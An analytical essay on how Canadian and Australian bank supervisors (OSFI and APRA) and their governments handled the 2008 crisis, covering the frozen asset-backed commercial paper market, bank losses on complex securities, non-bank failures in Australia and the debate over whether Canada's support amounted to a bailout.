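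Some other evidence supports Remolona's view. The Reserve Bank also warned about heavy borrowing by property investors in 2003 and 2004, the same period in which APRA ran its housing test. Officials at both institutions were therefore acting on similar worries several years before the crisis. Australia had also had a banking crisis in the early 1990s and the HIH collapse in 2001, so senior officials and bankers knew from experience what a failure was like.

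Elliott and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about supervisors in general. Laker (2010), in *Supervisory lessons from the global financial crisis*, summarises their argument as distinguishing a supervisor's ability to act from its willingness to do so. Ability depends on legal powers, staff, a clear strategy and good relations with other agencies. Willingness depends on a clear mandate, independence from politicians, and enough distance from the banks to avoid adopting their point of view.

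A supervisor needs both the ability and the will to act. It might have excellent powers but leave a profitable bank alone because intervening would be unpopular, or it might have strong convictions but lose in court because the law gave it no authority. The Inspector General of Banks had some ability to act in 1985 but showed little willingness to use it. Viñals (2010), who co-wrote the paper, argued in an article about it, *It's Hip to Be Square*, that supervisors must resist "collective euphoria" and need politicians to support them when they say no. The IMF (2015) reported the paper's warning that oversight would become harder as the rule book became more complex.

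### How much credit the supervisors deserve

Almost all of this praise came after the crisis. By 2010 commentators knew which banking systems had survived, and they naturally looked for virtues in those systems' supervisors. Any supervisor can point to some firm decisions and warnings. If American banks had survived and Australian banks had failed, commentators might have praised the Federal Reserve for its confidence in markets and blamed APRA for having too few staff.

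In February 2008, seven months before Lehman Brothers failed, the IMF published a favourable assessment of Canada's financial system and its supervision. But the IMF had also been reassuring about subprime mortgages in 2007, so its approval is not strong evidence that OSFI would do well in a crisis.

Laker was also judging his own work, but his speech is more useful than most because he gave much of the credit to others. He thought APRA had helped most before the crisis, by adopting conservative capital rules and keeping constant pressure on the banks. Once the crisis began, he said, a supervisor could not dramatically change events. He attributed the banks' stability during the crisis largely to government spending, interest-rate cuts, state guarantees, a falling Australian dollar and the quick recovery in China and the rest of Asia.

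An official trying to exaggerate APRA's importance would probably not have provided that list. His claim about the years before the crisis is harder to assess, because it flatters APRA and is the one outsiders have the least evidence for. It also overlaps with other explanations. If APRA's capital rules saved a bank, one can credit the rules or the supervisor who insisted on them, but should count the benefit only once.

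According to Laker, APRA assigned fewer people to each large bank than many foreign supervisors did, some of which had more than 100 staff for a single institution. American agencies kept permanent teams of examiners at their largest banks, including some that later needed rescuing. Laker preferred a small group of experienced supervisors and specialists, and considered comparison between banks one of their most powerful tools. He found that nothing focused a board's attention more than hearing from APRA that its bank lagged behind its rivals.

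He also described a mistake APRA made before the crisis, when it usually treated a foreign parent company as a source of support for its Australian business and relied on the parent's home supervisor to check the parent's health. In several cases, trouble at the parent destabilised an Australian business that was basically sound. APRA had given large foreign institutions the benefit of the doubt, the same kind of assumption that Remolona criticised elsewhere.

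The best case for the two supervisors is therefore that both had the power to act early, that APRA had shown at National Australia Bank that it would use this power, and that APRA's housing test led to stricter rules during a boom. In Canada, there is good evidence about OSFI's powers and methods but much less about particular interventions.

### The supervisors' later record

If attitudes were the main reason for success, their effects should have been visible in later years too. In 2018 an APRA-appointed panel that included Laker investigated Commonwealth Bank after a series of scandals. It concluded that the bank's financial success had made it less alert to other kinds of risk, and APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement. The same year a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, examined misconduct across the industry. In his interim report he noted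 that APRA had never gone to court over the misconduct.

A government-commissioned review of APRA in 2019 found it strong on traditional financial risks but slow and tentative on others, and too attached to working behind the scenes. Owen had asked for a much more aggressive supervisor than this after HIH. APRA promised to use its enforcement powers more readily.

Canada's worst recent case involved Toronto-Dominion, which had come through 2008 well. In October 2024 its American arm pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering, and the group agreed to pay about US$3 billion in penalties. American authorities also capped the size of its US retail business. They supervised that business directly, but OSFI supervised the whole group.

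Neither bank came close to insolvency, so these cases do not show that OSFI and APRA were bad at what they had done well in 2008. In his 2010 speech, Laker said it was an advantage that APRA was not distracted by consumer protection or money laundering, and this narrow mandate may have helped it concentrate on whether banks could pay their depositors. But under PAIRS, supervisors also had to score each bank's board, management and risk governance, and the panel found weaknesses in these areas at Commonwealth Bank. If APRA's staff could misjudge these areas at the country's largest bank in the 2010s, they could have misjudged them before 2008 as well.

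The IMF's 2019 assessment of Australia recommended more independence for APRA and closer examination of how banks were governed. In 2020, APRA replaced PAIRS and SOARS with a new model, partly because the risks facing institutions had changed. OSFI has also revised its methods. In its *Summary report*, a review of its latest framework, OSFI promised to make clear in its rating definitions that a bank without adverse findings may still be at risk.

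## Complex products that got past both supervisors

Neither OSFI nor APRA kept complex products out of its country. In August 2007 a Canadian market in short-term debt froze, trapping about C$32 billion of investors' money. CIBC and National Australia Bank lost money on securities tied to American mortgages, and several heavily indebted Australian investment firms collapsed. None of this brought down a large bank. Supervisors may have kept complex products small inside the banks, or the products may have gone elsewhere and happened to stay too small to threaten them.

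### How Canadian commercial paper became complex

An issuer of asset-backed commercial paper, usually a trust, might borrow $100 million for 30 days to buy five-year car loans. Every 30 days it repays its investors with money from new ones, or the same investors renew. The trust can pay as long as investors keep buying its paper.

Mondaq's *Canadian Approach Saves $32 Billion Asset-Backed Commercial Paper (ABCP) Market* puts the Canadian ABCP market at more than C$116 billion in August 2007. Non-bank firms sponsored the vehicles that issued C$32 billion of this paper, and banks sponsored the rest. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2008), Tiff Macklem of the federal finance department gave a similar split of C$80 billion for banks and C$35 billion for non-banks.

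The largest non-bank sponsor was Coventree, a Toronto firm founded in 1998. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Reasons for Decision* (2011), a ruling on what Coventree had told its shareholders, describes the business in detail. Its trusts bought ordinary loans, but they also practised what the industry called credit arbitrage, borrowing cheaply with short-term paper and taking on the risk of higher-yielding securities. Coventree received what was left after everyone else had been paid. By late 2006, credit arbitrage brought in about 80 per cent of Coventree's revenue.

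Coventree had no legal duty to repay the investors if a trust could not. It also did not need a prospectus, because securities law exempted debt with a term of up to a year and a high rating from an approved agency. Only DBRS would rate paper with the kind of backup that Coventree's trusts had. Nobody published the paper's trading prices, and no law required a sponsor to disclose what a trust owned.

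Investors earned almost no extra interest for the added risk. Non-bank paper paid 2 or 3 hundredths of a percentage point more than bank paper, or about $20 on $1 million lent for 30 days. Some Coventree paper had no backup, and Coventree could delay repaying it for up to 364 days. That paper paid about a tenth of a percentage point more than paper with backup, or roughly $80 on the same loan.

### Leverage inside the trusts

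Many of the trusts sold credit protection, which works like insurance on somebody else's debts. Suppose a trust raises $100 million from investors, puts it in treasury bills, and promises to cover a bank's losses on a $1 billion holding, but only after other investors have absorbed a large first share. The bank pays the trust 0.1 per cent of $1 billion a year, or $1 million, which adds one percentage point to the trust's return on its $100 million. Bankers called such a deal leveraged super senior because it covered the safest layer of a CDO and the amount covered was ten times the money the trust had raised.

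The trust would have to pay for actual losses only in a catastrophe, but the price of protection can move long before that. If nervous investors push it from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, replacing the contract would cost the bank another $5 million a year. With five years left, the difference is worth about $25 million, a quarter of the trust's assets, even if no borrower has defaulted. Without leverage, the difference would be $2.5 million.

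To protect the banks, these contracts required the trust to hand over more collateral when certain triggers were met. But the trusts had no money of their own, and Benefits Canada, a pensions magazine, pointed out that their sponsors had none either. A trust could meet a large collateral call only by selling more paper, probably when few people wanted to buy it.

People in the business knew about the leverage. When Coventree sold shares to the public in November 2006, it listed "extreme leverage" among its weaknesses in its presentation to investors. David Allan, who had run CIBC's securitisation and credit structuring business, joined in January 2007 and found on his first day that the trusts were even more leveraged than he had expected. But in *Musical Chairs*, Pozios and Underwood (2009) recall that lawyers and rating agencies had treated collateral calls and a general market disruption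 as remote possibilities.

### Why the backup lines did not pay

Most paper came with a liquidity line, a bank's promise to lend the trust money to repay investors if the trust could not find buyers for new paper. Outside Canada, the bank usually had to lend no matter why the paper had not sold. The banks backing Coventree's paper had to lend only if there was a "general market disruption" and DBRS reconfirmed its rating of the trust's assets.

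Contracts defined a general market disruption differently, but usually the trouble had to affect more than one trust or sponsor. Investors therefore had a promise that might not cover the most likely problem, a loss of confidence in one sponsor's assets.

Confidence fell during the summer of 2007 as American subprime borrowers defaulted. In April, Coventree had put its trusts' total subprime exposure at 7.4 per cent, but the commission's staff later complained that it had not broken the figure down by trust. An investor who held paper from one trust could not tell whether that trust's exposure was zero or 30 per cent, so the safest response was to stop renewing.

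Royal Bank's securities dealer stopped selling Coventree's paper on 27 July. On 13 August the non-bank market froze, and the sponsors tried to draw on their backup credit lines, but most of the lenders refused. According to Benefits Canada, OSFI's superintendent, Julie Dickson, attributed the refusals to disagreements over the terms of the lines.

Canadian banks supported the trusts they had sponsored, though they had no legal obligation to. This helped holders of bank paper but probably hurt the other investors, because with more than two-thirds of the market still being repaid, a lender to Coventree's trusts could argue that there was no general disruption.

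### What OSFI's capital rule had to do with it

Critics blamed OSFI for the clause. The 1988 international rules let banks promise loans of less than a year without holding any capital against them. As securitisation grew, this worried OSFI and its American counterparts, and in 2004 they began to require capital for credit lines that paid in nearly all circumstances. OSFI still required none for lines that paid only in a general market disruption, so Canadian banks could offer this weaker promise more cheaply.

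John McCallum, an opposition member of the finance committee, suggested that such lines had moved risk from institutions to individuals. Dickson replied that OSFI's rule was sound from a bank supervisor's point of view, since banks should hold capital only for risks they actually took. She also argued that the rule could not have shaped the non-bank market, because about 90 per cent of the lines came from foreign banks, which it did not bind. OSFI estimated that Canadian banks had supplied only C$1.8 billion.

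Her best evidence was that Canadian banks, under the same OSFI rule, offered the stronger lines in the United States because American investors and rating agencies would accept nothing else. Benefits Canada reports that she thought sponsors in Canada had probably chosen the weaker lines because they cost less. Standard & Poor's had publicly explained why it would not rate paper with the weaker lines. DBRS accepted them, arguing that Canadian trusts held more spare assets to cover losses.

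So the capital rule was probably not the main cause. It may have helped make the clause normal in Canada, since some bank-sponsored trusts also used it, but the sponsors could not have sold the paper without DBRS's rating and willing investors.

OSFI made a different mistake by assuming that a bank with a disruption-only line had passed the risk to investors. When the investors pulled out, the banks took the risk back to protect their reputations. If all C$80 billion of bank-sponsored paper had counted at full value, Canada's 10 per cent capital target would have required C$8 billion of capital. The true figure would have been lower, because some lines already carried a charge and some assets had low risk weights. Still, the rules often required no capital for the risk the banks were running. OSFI later proposed changing the zero charge and requiring more capital for complex securitisations,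 according to the trade newspaper Investment Executive.

### What officials knew before the freeze

Several public bodies had seen part of the problem. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of Canada, told members of parliament that the bank had twice drawn attention to the clause, and that investors and sponsors had largely ignored it. Dickson said OSFI had known about the public debate between the rating agencies. OSFI had also helped international regulators with a 2005 report on complex products, including whether investors, banks and regulators understood them.

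Another warning came from Toronto-Dominion, which had avoided the non-bank paper. One committee member recalled its president saying that he did not understand who would be paid first if something went wrong. When another member asked whether OSFI had sounded the alarm, Dickson answered that "there was no alarm to be sounded" because the market was functioning, as it had for 17 years.

That record was of little use to investors because the product had changed. Trusts that had once held car loans and credit-card debt were now selling leveraged credit protection. Dickson said that non-bank trusts had become much more complex and aggressive than the plain ones banks set up, and that one should worry when a product changes and "you don't see it".

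She also maintained that OSFI's job was to protect depositors, while provincial securities commissions protected investors. That was legally accurate, but the commissions had exempted the paper from a prospectus because of its rating, so in practice both kinds of regulator left it to DBRS and the buyers to judge the paper. Chant's study of the crisis describes an informal forum where OSFI, the Bank of Canada, the finance department and the four largest provinces' securities regulators already met. But the securities regulators did not form a working group on the paper until December 2007, four months after the freeze, according to their umbrella body, the CSA (2008).

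### Who held the paper and how they got out

Most buyers were large institutions. The biggest was the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which invests Quebec's public pension money. It held between a third and a half of Coventree's paper and had also been a major shareholder in the company. OSFI did not supervise the Caisse. Among the institutions it did supervise, OSFI found that pension plans held virtually none of the non-bank paper and that very few banks and insurers held a significant amount.

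Some ordinary savers had bought it too, though most brokers had not offered it to them. Investment Executive reports that the brokers who explained why to the industry's self-regulatory body cited the product's complexity and the small profit. Sponsors kept about 0.29 per cent a year after administrative costs, or C$2.9 million on C$1 billion of paper.

National Bank, whose dealer led the group that sold Coventree's paper, promised to buy back C$1.85 billion, taking on a loss that legally fell on its customers. By 24 August 2007 it had bought C$999 million from eight of its own mutual funds (Grant and Partridge, 2007).

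On 16 August the main investors and the foreign banks agreed to a standstill, known as the Montreal Accord. The banks would not demand more collateral and the investors would not demand repayment. If the banks had seized the collateral, they would have had to sell assets into a market with few buyers. The investors then formed a committee under Purdy Crawford, a corporate lawyer, to find a permanent solution.

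The committee's plan replaced the short-term paper with notes that lasted about as long as the assets behind them. The trusts no longer had to find new buyers every month, so a loss of confidence could not stop them from paying. An Ontario court approved the plan in June 2008, and it took effect in January 2009. Macklem had praised it as a private solution without public money or guarantees, but by the time it took effect, the federal government and three provinces had agreed to help provide collateral if the trusts needed more.

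Small investors got their money back in full. *Canadian ABCP restructuring finally complete* mentions one from Calgary who recovered C$658,000. It warns that larger holders could still lose money, because about C$20 billion of the underlying assets were subprime securities and CDOs with leveraged super senior swaps. Most of the new notes would not mature until the end of 2016. *Canada's ABCP Crisis* (Brzezinski, 2009) gives an estimated resale value of 25 to 50 cents on the dollar, so a company that had invested $10 million for a month might have raised $2.5 million to $5 million by selling.

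Regulators later reached settlements with seven institutions totalling C$138.8 million, including C$75 million from National Bank's dealer, according to Investment Executive's *Firms to pay $138.8 million as ABCP settlements approved*. The total was less than 0.5 per cent of the value of the frozen paper.

### Losses inside CIBC and National Australia Bank

The commercial paper was mostly outside OSFI's authority. CIBC is a better test of whether OSFI kept complex products out of the banks, because OSFI supervised it directly. CIBC lost more than any other Canadian bank on securities tied to American home loans. It had bought protection on some of them from bond insurers, and that protection also lost value as the insurers weakened.

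OSFI knew in general terms that its banks were buying such products. Dickson told the finance committee that OSFI staff had visited institutions to discuss the risks and to check whether they employed people who understood them. But she said each bank was responsible for deciding whether it understood a product, and its board for knowing what the bank was doing. OSFI relied mainly on banks' capital to absorb losses if they misjudged a product. She cited no instance of OSFI telling a bank to buy less.

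CIBC's equity was 4.1 per cent of its assets at the end of 2006. A sudden loss of 2 per cent of its assets would have used up about half of that equity, while the same loss would have left UBS, which started with 2.3 per cent, with almost none. CIBC also had a large deposit base and the profits of an ordinary Canadian bank, and it raised new capital from private investors early in 2008, before conditions were at their worst. OSFI's capital rules may therefore have saved CIBC from a mistake that its supervisors had not stopped, though they might not have been enough if the bank had bought twice as much.

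National Australia Bank had even more reason to be careful, because earlier in the decade it had lost A$2 billion on HomeSide, an American mortgage-servicing company. That was more than five times what it lost in the 2004 currency-options scandal, though Davis notes that it got much less publicity. The bank still bought CDOs, and in 2008 it had to set money aside against losses on them.

APRA keeps its assessments of individual banks secret, so it is hard to establish what it knew about these holdings. The Reserve Bank of Australia discussed CDOs in September 2007, but it drew attention to local councils and other investors that had bought them directly. The banks' holdings seemed small at the time. They were small enough for National Australia to survive, but its provisions the next year show that a bank could misjudge even a modest exposure.

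The bank's ordinary profits left room for such an error. Its equity was 5.7 per cent of assets in 2006. If it earned the 15 per cent return on equity typical of the major banks, its yearly profit would have been nearly 0.9 per cent of assets, so it could have lost that much in a year before its capital began to shrink. APRA's response to the currency-options scandal may also have helped unintentionally. When Basel II began in January 2008, National Australia was the only one of the four major banks that could not yet use its own models to lower the capital required for its loans.

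### Australian failures outside APRA's reach

Australia's first casualties were two hedge funds, Basis and Absolute Capital, which failed in July 2007. The mortgage securitiser RAMS ran short of funding the next month. Sales of Australia's own asset-backed commercial paper fell sharply as investors became wary of structured credit worldwide, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Asset-backed Commercial Paper Market* (2008). In October the Reserve Bank began to accept such paper as security for loans to banks.

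Many of the later failures had little to do with American mortgages. Babcock & Brown, an investment bank, bought assets such as infrastructure and sold them to funds it managed, which borrowed heavily. Suppose a fund buys a toll road for $1 billion with $700 million of debt, and later values it at $1.2 billion. The fund can then borrow another $140 million at the same ratio of debt to value and pay this out to investors as if it were income. If the road proves to be worth only $800 million, the fund's $840 million debt exceeds the value of the road. Davis reports that some commentators compared these structures to Ponzi schemes. A 1998 Australian law had made such funds easier to run by removing the requirement for an independent trustee.

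The broker Opes Prime lent clients money against their shares and took legal title to the shares. When Opes failed in 2008, the banks it had borrowed from seized them. A client with $1 million of shares and a $400,000 loan was left with a claim on a bankrupt broker for the remaining $600,000, which the client might have thought was safe.

Storm Financial, an advisory firm, encouraged clients to mortgage their homes and borrow again to buy shares. For example, a couple might raise $300,000 against their house, add a $600,000 loan secured on the shares, and invest $900,000. If the lender sells the shares after they have fallen by 30 per cent, the sale raises $630,000. After repaying the $600,000 loan, the couple has $30,000 left and still owes $300,000 on the house. By March 2009 the Australian market had fallen by much more than 30 per cent.

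At the end of the decade, about A$20 billion of savings was still frozen in property and mortgage funds. These funds had promised to repay on demand or at short notice, but had invested in assets that could take months to sell. Many savers were already asking to withdraw when the government guaranteed bank deposits in October 2008, which gave them another reason to leave.

In all these cases the losses fell mainly on investors. Savers in a frozen fund had to wait for their money, but the fund did not have to sell its buildings for whatever it could get. At Opes Prime, the banks' right to seize the shares protected them at the clients' expense, though the banks later paid some compensation to limit the damage to their reputations. Some of the failed companies had borrowed from banks, and those loans probably added to the A$5.3 billion the five largest banks set aside for bad debts in late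 2008, an amount they could cover out of profits.

The firms that APRA did not supervise were also fairly small. Davis's figures show that finance companies and investment banks without prudential supervision held 5 per cent of the assets of Australian financial institutions in December 2007, while banks and other licensed deposit-takers held 51 per cent. Few of the firms without prudential supervision relied on the very short-term loans that had forced American investment banks into rapid asset sales, and many of their assets were too hard to sell quickly anyway.

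The separation was not perfect. On 28 January 2008 the Australian stock exchange had to suspend settlement because one broker, Tricom, could not get back shares it had lent. Still, speakers in the discussion after Remolona's comments at the Reserve Bank's 2011 conference agreed that the failures had hurt many investors without spreading to the rest of the financial system.

### Kept small, or small by chance?

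There is a good case that the two supervisors limited complexity where it could have ruined a bank. OSFI began charging capital for the more dangerous backup lines in 2004. Canadian banks provided very little backup to the non-bank trusts, and the trusts that banks sponsored held plainer assets. The major Australian banks held few CDOs for their size. Anita Anand, a law professor writing in a Wilson Center publication, credits Canada's framework with helping to prevent contagion, even though the issuers of the commercial paper escaped some disclosure and supervision.

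But supervised banks were involved in the non-bank market at almost every stage. Dealers owned by four of Canada's Big Six banks sold Coventree's paper, and some of the risk came back to the banks when the market froze. National Bank promised to buy C$1.85 billion of paper, which would have been worth between about C$460 million and C$925 million at the resale values Brzezinski gives. The bank could afford the loss, but no rule had prevented its customers from holding three times as much of the paper.

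Canada's commercial paper market was not small by international standards either. The American market was worth close to US$1 trillion, and Canada's economy was about a tenth the size of America's, so the two markets were roughly in proportion to their economies. Only the non-bank part of the Canadian market froze, and no official had chosen its size. Osgoode Hall Law School, introducing a book on the crisis, suggests that a disorderly collapse could have thrown Canadian and foreign credit derivative markets into chaos. Publicity for a book may exaggerate, but the banks on the other side of the contracts took the danger seriously enough to agree to a standstill within three days.

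Complex products were also spreading in Australia until the crisis interrupted them, and the law relied on disclosure to protect investors. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which oversaw investment products, believed that markets were efficient and that officials should intervene as little as possible.

The evidence therefore fits the first reading for most banks' own balance sheets and the second for the rest of the system. Even for the banks, it does not show that supervisors kept complex holdings small. The capital charges, meetings and reminders to boards that Dickson described left CIBC free to decide how much to buy.

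## Government support and good fortune

If supervisors left the banks fairly free to take risks, the banks may have survived because of government support or luck rather than supervision. Some critics in Canada argue that the state rescued the banks without buying shares in them. Australian banks had to keep renewing foreign loans when lenders trusted hardly any bank, and they used a government guarantee to do so. Australia also entered the crisis with economic advantages that bank supervisors had not created.

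### What the two governments did

Davis describes the Australian measures in the table. The Canadian purchase figures come from a government answer to parliament on openparliament.ca. *The Big Banks' Big Secret* (Macdonald 2012), a study for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, gives the peak amounts of the loans to Canadian banks.

| Measure | Size | Who bore the risk | Result for the state |
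|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guarantee of bank debt | A$157 billion at its peak | Taxpayers, if a bank defaulted | Substantial fees |
| Australian purchases of mortgage securities | A$8 billion, later enlarged | The government, as an investor in the securities | Davis gives no gain or loss |
| Canadian purchases of insured mortgages | C$69.4 billion, out of C$125 billion authorised | Mortgage insurers, with the government behind them | A profit |
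| Bank of Canada loans | C$41 billion at their peak | The Bank of Canada, if a bank failed and its collateral fell short | Banks repaid in full |
| US Federal Reserve loans to Canadian banks | C$33 billion at their peak | The Federal Reserve, on similar terms | Banks repaid in full |
| Canadian guarantee of bank debt | Nothing | Nobody, because no bank used it | No cost |

### Australian loans and guarantees

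The Reserve Bank of Australia lent through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back later for slightly more, which works like a secured loan. From late 2007 the Reserve Bank accepted a growing range of securities, and eventually let banks use securities backed by their own mortgages. A bank could pool A$1 billion of home loans, keep the resulting securities, and exchange them for perhaps A$900 million of cash when it ran short. The Reserve Bank would lose money only if the bank failed and the loans then fetched less than A$900 million.

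But the banks also owed American dollars, which the Reserve Bank could not create. After Lehman Brothers failed, the Reserve Bank arranged currency swaps with the US Federal Reserve, exchanging Australian dollars for American ones and agreeing to reverse the exchange later. It lent the American dollars to banks against Australian securities. If a bank had defaulted, the Reserve Bank would have borne any loss and still had to return the Federal Reserve's dollars.

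Australia's bank guarantee was the most important measure. The government had planned to legislate in the week of 12 October 2008 to insure deposits of up to A$20,000. After some foreign governments guaranteed their banks, it instead guaranteed deposits far above that limit, charging a fee for cover above A$1 million, and offered to guarantee banks' wholesale debt for a fee.

Suppose a bank would have to pay 6 per cent to borrow A$1 billion on its own credit. With a government guarantee, lenders accept 4.5 per cent, and the bank pays the government a fee of 0.7 per cent. The bank saves A$8 million a year and the government collects A$7 million. The government makes money as long as the bank survives, but it has still given the bank a subsidy, because nobody else would have taken on the risk for that fee.

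Davis thinks the Australian guarantee was underpriced compared with those of foreign governments. If the fee was half a percentage point too low, the banks gained almost A$800 million a year at the peak, a small sum compared with what they were setting aside for bad debts. They probably benefited more from being able to borrow abroad at all. Regional banks complained that the pricing favoured the four major banks, which had better credit ratings.

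The other two measures did less for the major banks. The government bought mortgage securities mainly to help smaller lenders compete with the major banks. The ban on short selling stopped investors from selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. It covered all shares from 21 September 2008 and only financial shares from November until May 2009. The ban put no public money at risk, but in March 2009 bank shares were still far below their peak.

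### Canadian purchases and loans

CMHC, the government's mortgage insurer, bought its first C$5 billion of insured mortgages at an auction on 16 October 2008, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Government of Canada Strengthens Canadian Advantage in Credit Markets*. It borrowed the money from the federal government, which raised it by selling bonds and treasury bills. Banks that sold mortgages gave up years of interest payments in return for immediate cash. They passed on little risk of default, because the insurers and the government already bore most of it.

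About 663,000 mortgages went into the programme, and 2,595 of them (0.4 per cent) had defaulted by November 2011. The insurers covered the losses. The government made money because the mortgages earned more interest than the government paid on its own bonds. Benefits Canada puts the profit at 1 per cent, while HuffPost Canada's *Don't Call it a Bailout. It Wasn't*, a defence of the banks, cites a CMHC estimate of C$2.5 billion in net revenue. The two figures would roughly agree if the 1 per cent was an annual margin earned over three or four years.

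Ministers and officials said that the purchases put no additional risk on taxpayers. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Recession of 2008–09 in Canada* likewise says that only mortgages the government had already insured were eligible. But *Don't Call it a Bailout* acknowledges that banks had to obtain insurance for some existing mortgages. The banks had carried the risk on those loans, and insurers now took it on for a premium, with government backing. Some risk therefore moved to the public, although the article calls these mortgages low-risk, so the expected losses were probably small.

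The government's standing guarantees were a much larger commitment than the purchases. The Center for American Progress estimates that the state guaranteed as much as 70 per cent of all Canadian mortgages in some form at the end of 2008. A sceptic could reasonably say that Canada had promised much of its rescue before the crisis began.

The Bank of Canada lent to banks for up to a year, mostly against mortgage securities and provincial bonds. It also accepted car loans and similar assets, but lent only 60 per cent of their value. No bank could take more than a quarter of the total.

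Canada also offered to guarantee banks' wholesale debt, but the offer expired unused at the end of 2009, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Bank Debt Guarantee Programs*. The finance minister, Jim Flaherty, had promised not to let foreign support schemes put Canadian banks at a competitive disadvantage, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Government of Canada Announces Additional Support for Canadian Credit Markets*. Investment Executive reports that the banks objected to an international comparison that put Canadian guarantees at more than 11 per cent of national output, although the banks had used only a fraction of that amount.

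It is fair to leave an unused guarantee out of the cost to taxpayers, but it may still have helped the banks. A lender deciding whether to renew a three-month loan to a Canadian bank knew the bank could issue guaranteed debt if it ran into trouble.

Canada revived the mortgage purchases during the pandemic. In 2020 it authorised C$150 billion but bought only about C$5.8 billion, according to CMHC's *Insured Mortgage Purchase Program (IMPP)*.

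### Did Canada have a bailout?

HuffPost Canada (2012) reports that Canada's banks began borrowing billions from the Bank of Canada and the Federal Reserve in October 2008. Four months later, Prime Minister Stephen Harper said that Canada had the only Western banks "where we're not looking at bailouts or anything like that".

Macdonald estimated that support for Canadian banks peaked at C$114 billion in March 2009, or 7 per cent of that year's national output. He added the central bank loans outstanding at the time to the mortgages CMHC had bought by then. The three programmes peaked at different times, so their separate peaks add up to a higher figure, C$143 billion. The total is fairly reliable, since CMHC and the Bank of Canada published their overall figures and journalists had forced the release of the Federal Reserve's.

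Macdonald also estimated how much each bank received:

| Bank | Peak support | Peak support as % of the bank's market value |
|---|---|---|
| CIBC | C$21 billion | 148% |
| Bank of Montreal | C$17 billion | 118% |
| Bank of Nova Scotia | C$25 billion | 100% |
| Toronto-Dominion | C$26 billion | 69% |
| Royal Bank | C$25 billion | 63% |

These figures are much less certain, because CMHC and the Bank of Canada refused to name the banks they had helped. To estimate the mortgage purchases, Macdonald looked for unusual increases in mortgage sales in the banks' quarterly reports. For example, CIBC normally securitised and sold about C$375 million of new mortgages a quarter, but it sold almost C$3 billion in late 2008 and more than C$6 billion in the next quarter. He assumed that CMHC had bought the excess. His estimate for all the banks together was C$64 billion, close to the true figure of C$69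 billion.

The method worked less well for the Bank of Canada's loans. CIBC's repos in Canadian dollars rose from about C$22 billion to almost C$40 billion in November 2008, which suggested that the Bank of Canada had lent it about C$18 billion. Macdonald reduced this to C$7.6 billion after allowing for the limit of a quarter per bank and some excess collateral. From January 2009 he no longer had suitable data, so he assumed that most banks kept their 2008 shares of the lending. The 148 per cent figure for CIBC depends on these results, which he called very approximate.

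Macdonald described the three banks whose support reached 100 per cent or more of their market value as "completely under water", which is misleading. A bank with $100 of assets and shares worth $5 in total could borrow $6 from the central bank against $8 of good mortgages. Its support would equal 120 per cent of its market value, but its shareholders would have lost nothing.

He also called the total a subsidy of C$3,400 for every Canadian, but the subsidy in a loan is the interest the borrower saves, not the amount lent. If a central bank lends C$10 billion for a year at 2 per cent when private lenders would charge 4 per cent, the subsidy is C$200 million.

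The banks replied that a bailout means saving a failing business, and that none of them was failing. In 2012 Nathalie Clark of the Canadian Bankers Association told the Senate of Canada that no Canadian bank had faced insolvency or needed a taxpayer-funded bailout. *Don't Call it a Bailout* adds that the government bought no shares in the banks, and that the support was meant to keep credit flowing to households and businesses.

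The article goes too far in claiming that the banks were not in financial difficulty. Macdonald calculates that by the end of January 2009 the Bank of Canada and the Federal Reserve were providing 54 per cent of the money Canadian banks raised through repos. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of Canada, later said that the country's core funding markets had "seized up". HuffPost Canada took a middle view, saying that there had been a bailout but that it was not secret and had not taken C$114 billion from taxpayers.

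### Illiquid or insolvent?

Whether the banks were illiquid or insolvent matters more than whether this support is called a bailout. An illiquid bank has enough assets to repay its debts but cannot turn those assets into cash in time, while an insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth.

Suppose a bank owes $95 and has made $100 of loans. If its borrowers will eventually repay $99, it is solvent. But if its lenders all want their money this week, it may have to sell the loans for $90 and fail. In that case, a central bank can lend to it and expect to be repaid. But if the borrowers will only repay $90, the central bank's loan just delays the failure.

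Canadian banks' repayment of their loans does not prove that they were sound, because support can also help a weak bank's assets recover. An independent valuation of each bank's assets in October 2008, before the guarantees and purchases, would be much better evidence. Results from the mortgage auctions could also help. CMHC published the highest, lowest and average yields it accepted, according to a 2009 government answer on openparliament.ca, but not the sellers' names. Those names might show which banks were in the most trouble, because a bank desperate for cash would probably have accepted a lower price.

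When the crisis began, APRA tested how individual Australian banks would cope with a sharp fall in foreign funding, according to Laker. He did not give the results, which might show how long each bank could have lasted without the government guarantee.

The available evidence suggests that the banks were illiquid rather than insolvent. The five largest Canadian banks earned C$27 billion between late 2008 and the middle of 2010, and only CIBC and Royal Bank had a quarter with a loss. CIBC, probably the weakest of them, had raised capital from private investors early in 2008, before the large support programmes began. Shareholders are paid last if a bank fails, so these investors must have thought it solvent. The capital that Australian banks raised in late 2008 is weaker evidence, because by then investors knew about the government guarantee.

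A solvent bank can become insolvent if it has to pay too much for its funding. If a bank borrows half its money in wholesale markets and the interest rate on it rises by 2 percentage points, the extra interest each year equals 1 per cent of the bank's assets. That is more than a major Australian bank normally earned. The bank could charge its own borrowers more, but some of them might then default.

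### China, public spending and interest rates

Australian banks also benefited from an economy that kept growing. Chinese demand for commodities supported mining companies and the businesses around them, so fewer borrowers defaulted. From October 2008, the government announced A$90 billion of extra spending and other measures over four years. Davis considers it an open question how much this stimulus and the resources boom each helped Australia avoid recession.

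The Australian government could spend freely because years of budget surpluses had left it with little debt. The Reserve Bank had also been raising interest rates since 2002, so it could cut them a long way. A household with a A$300,000 variable-rate mortgage saved A$3,000 a year in interest for each percentage point of the cuts that its bank passed on.

The Australian dollar also fell, which helped exporters but could have ruined banks with unprotected debts in US dollars. A debt of US$100 million that was worth A$110 million would have grown to A$140 million after a large enough fall. Davis notes that Australian banks had generally hedged this risk with contracts that offset such losses. The weaker currency therefore helped the economy without adding to the banks' debts, which was partly good luck and partly good management.

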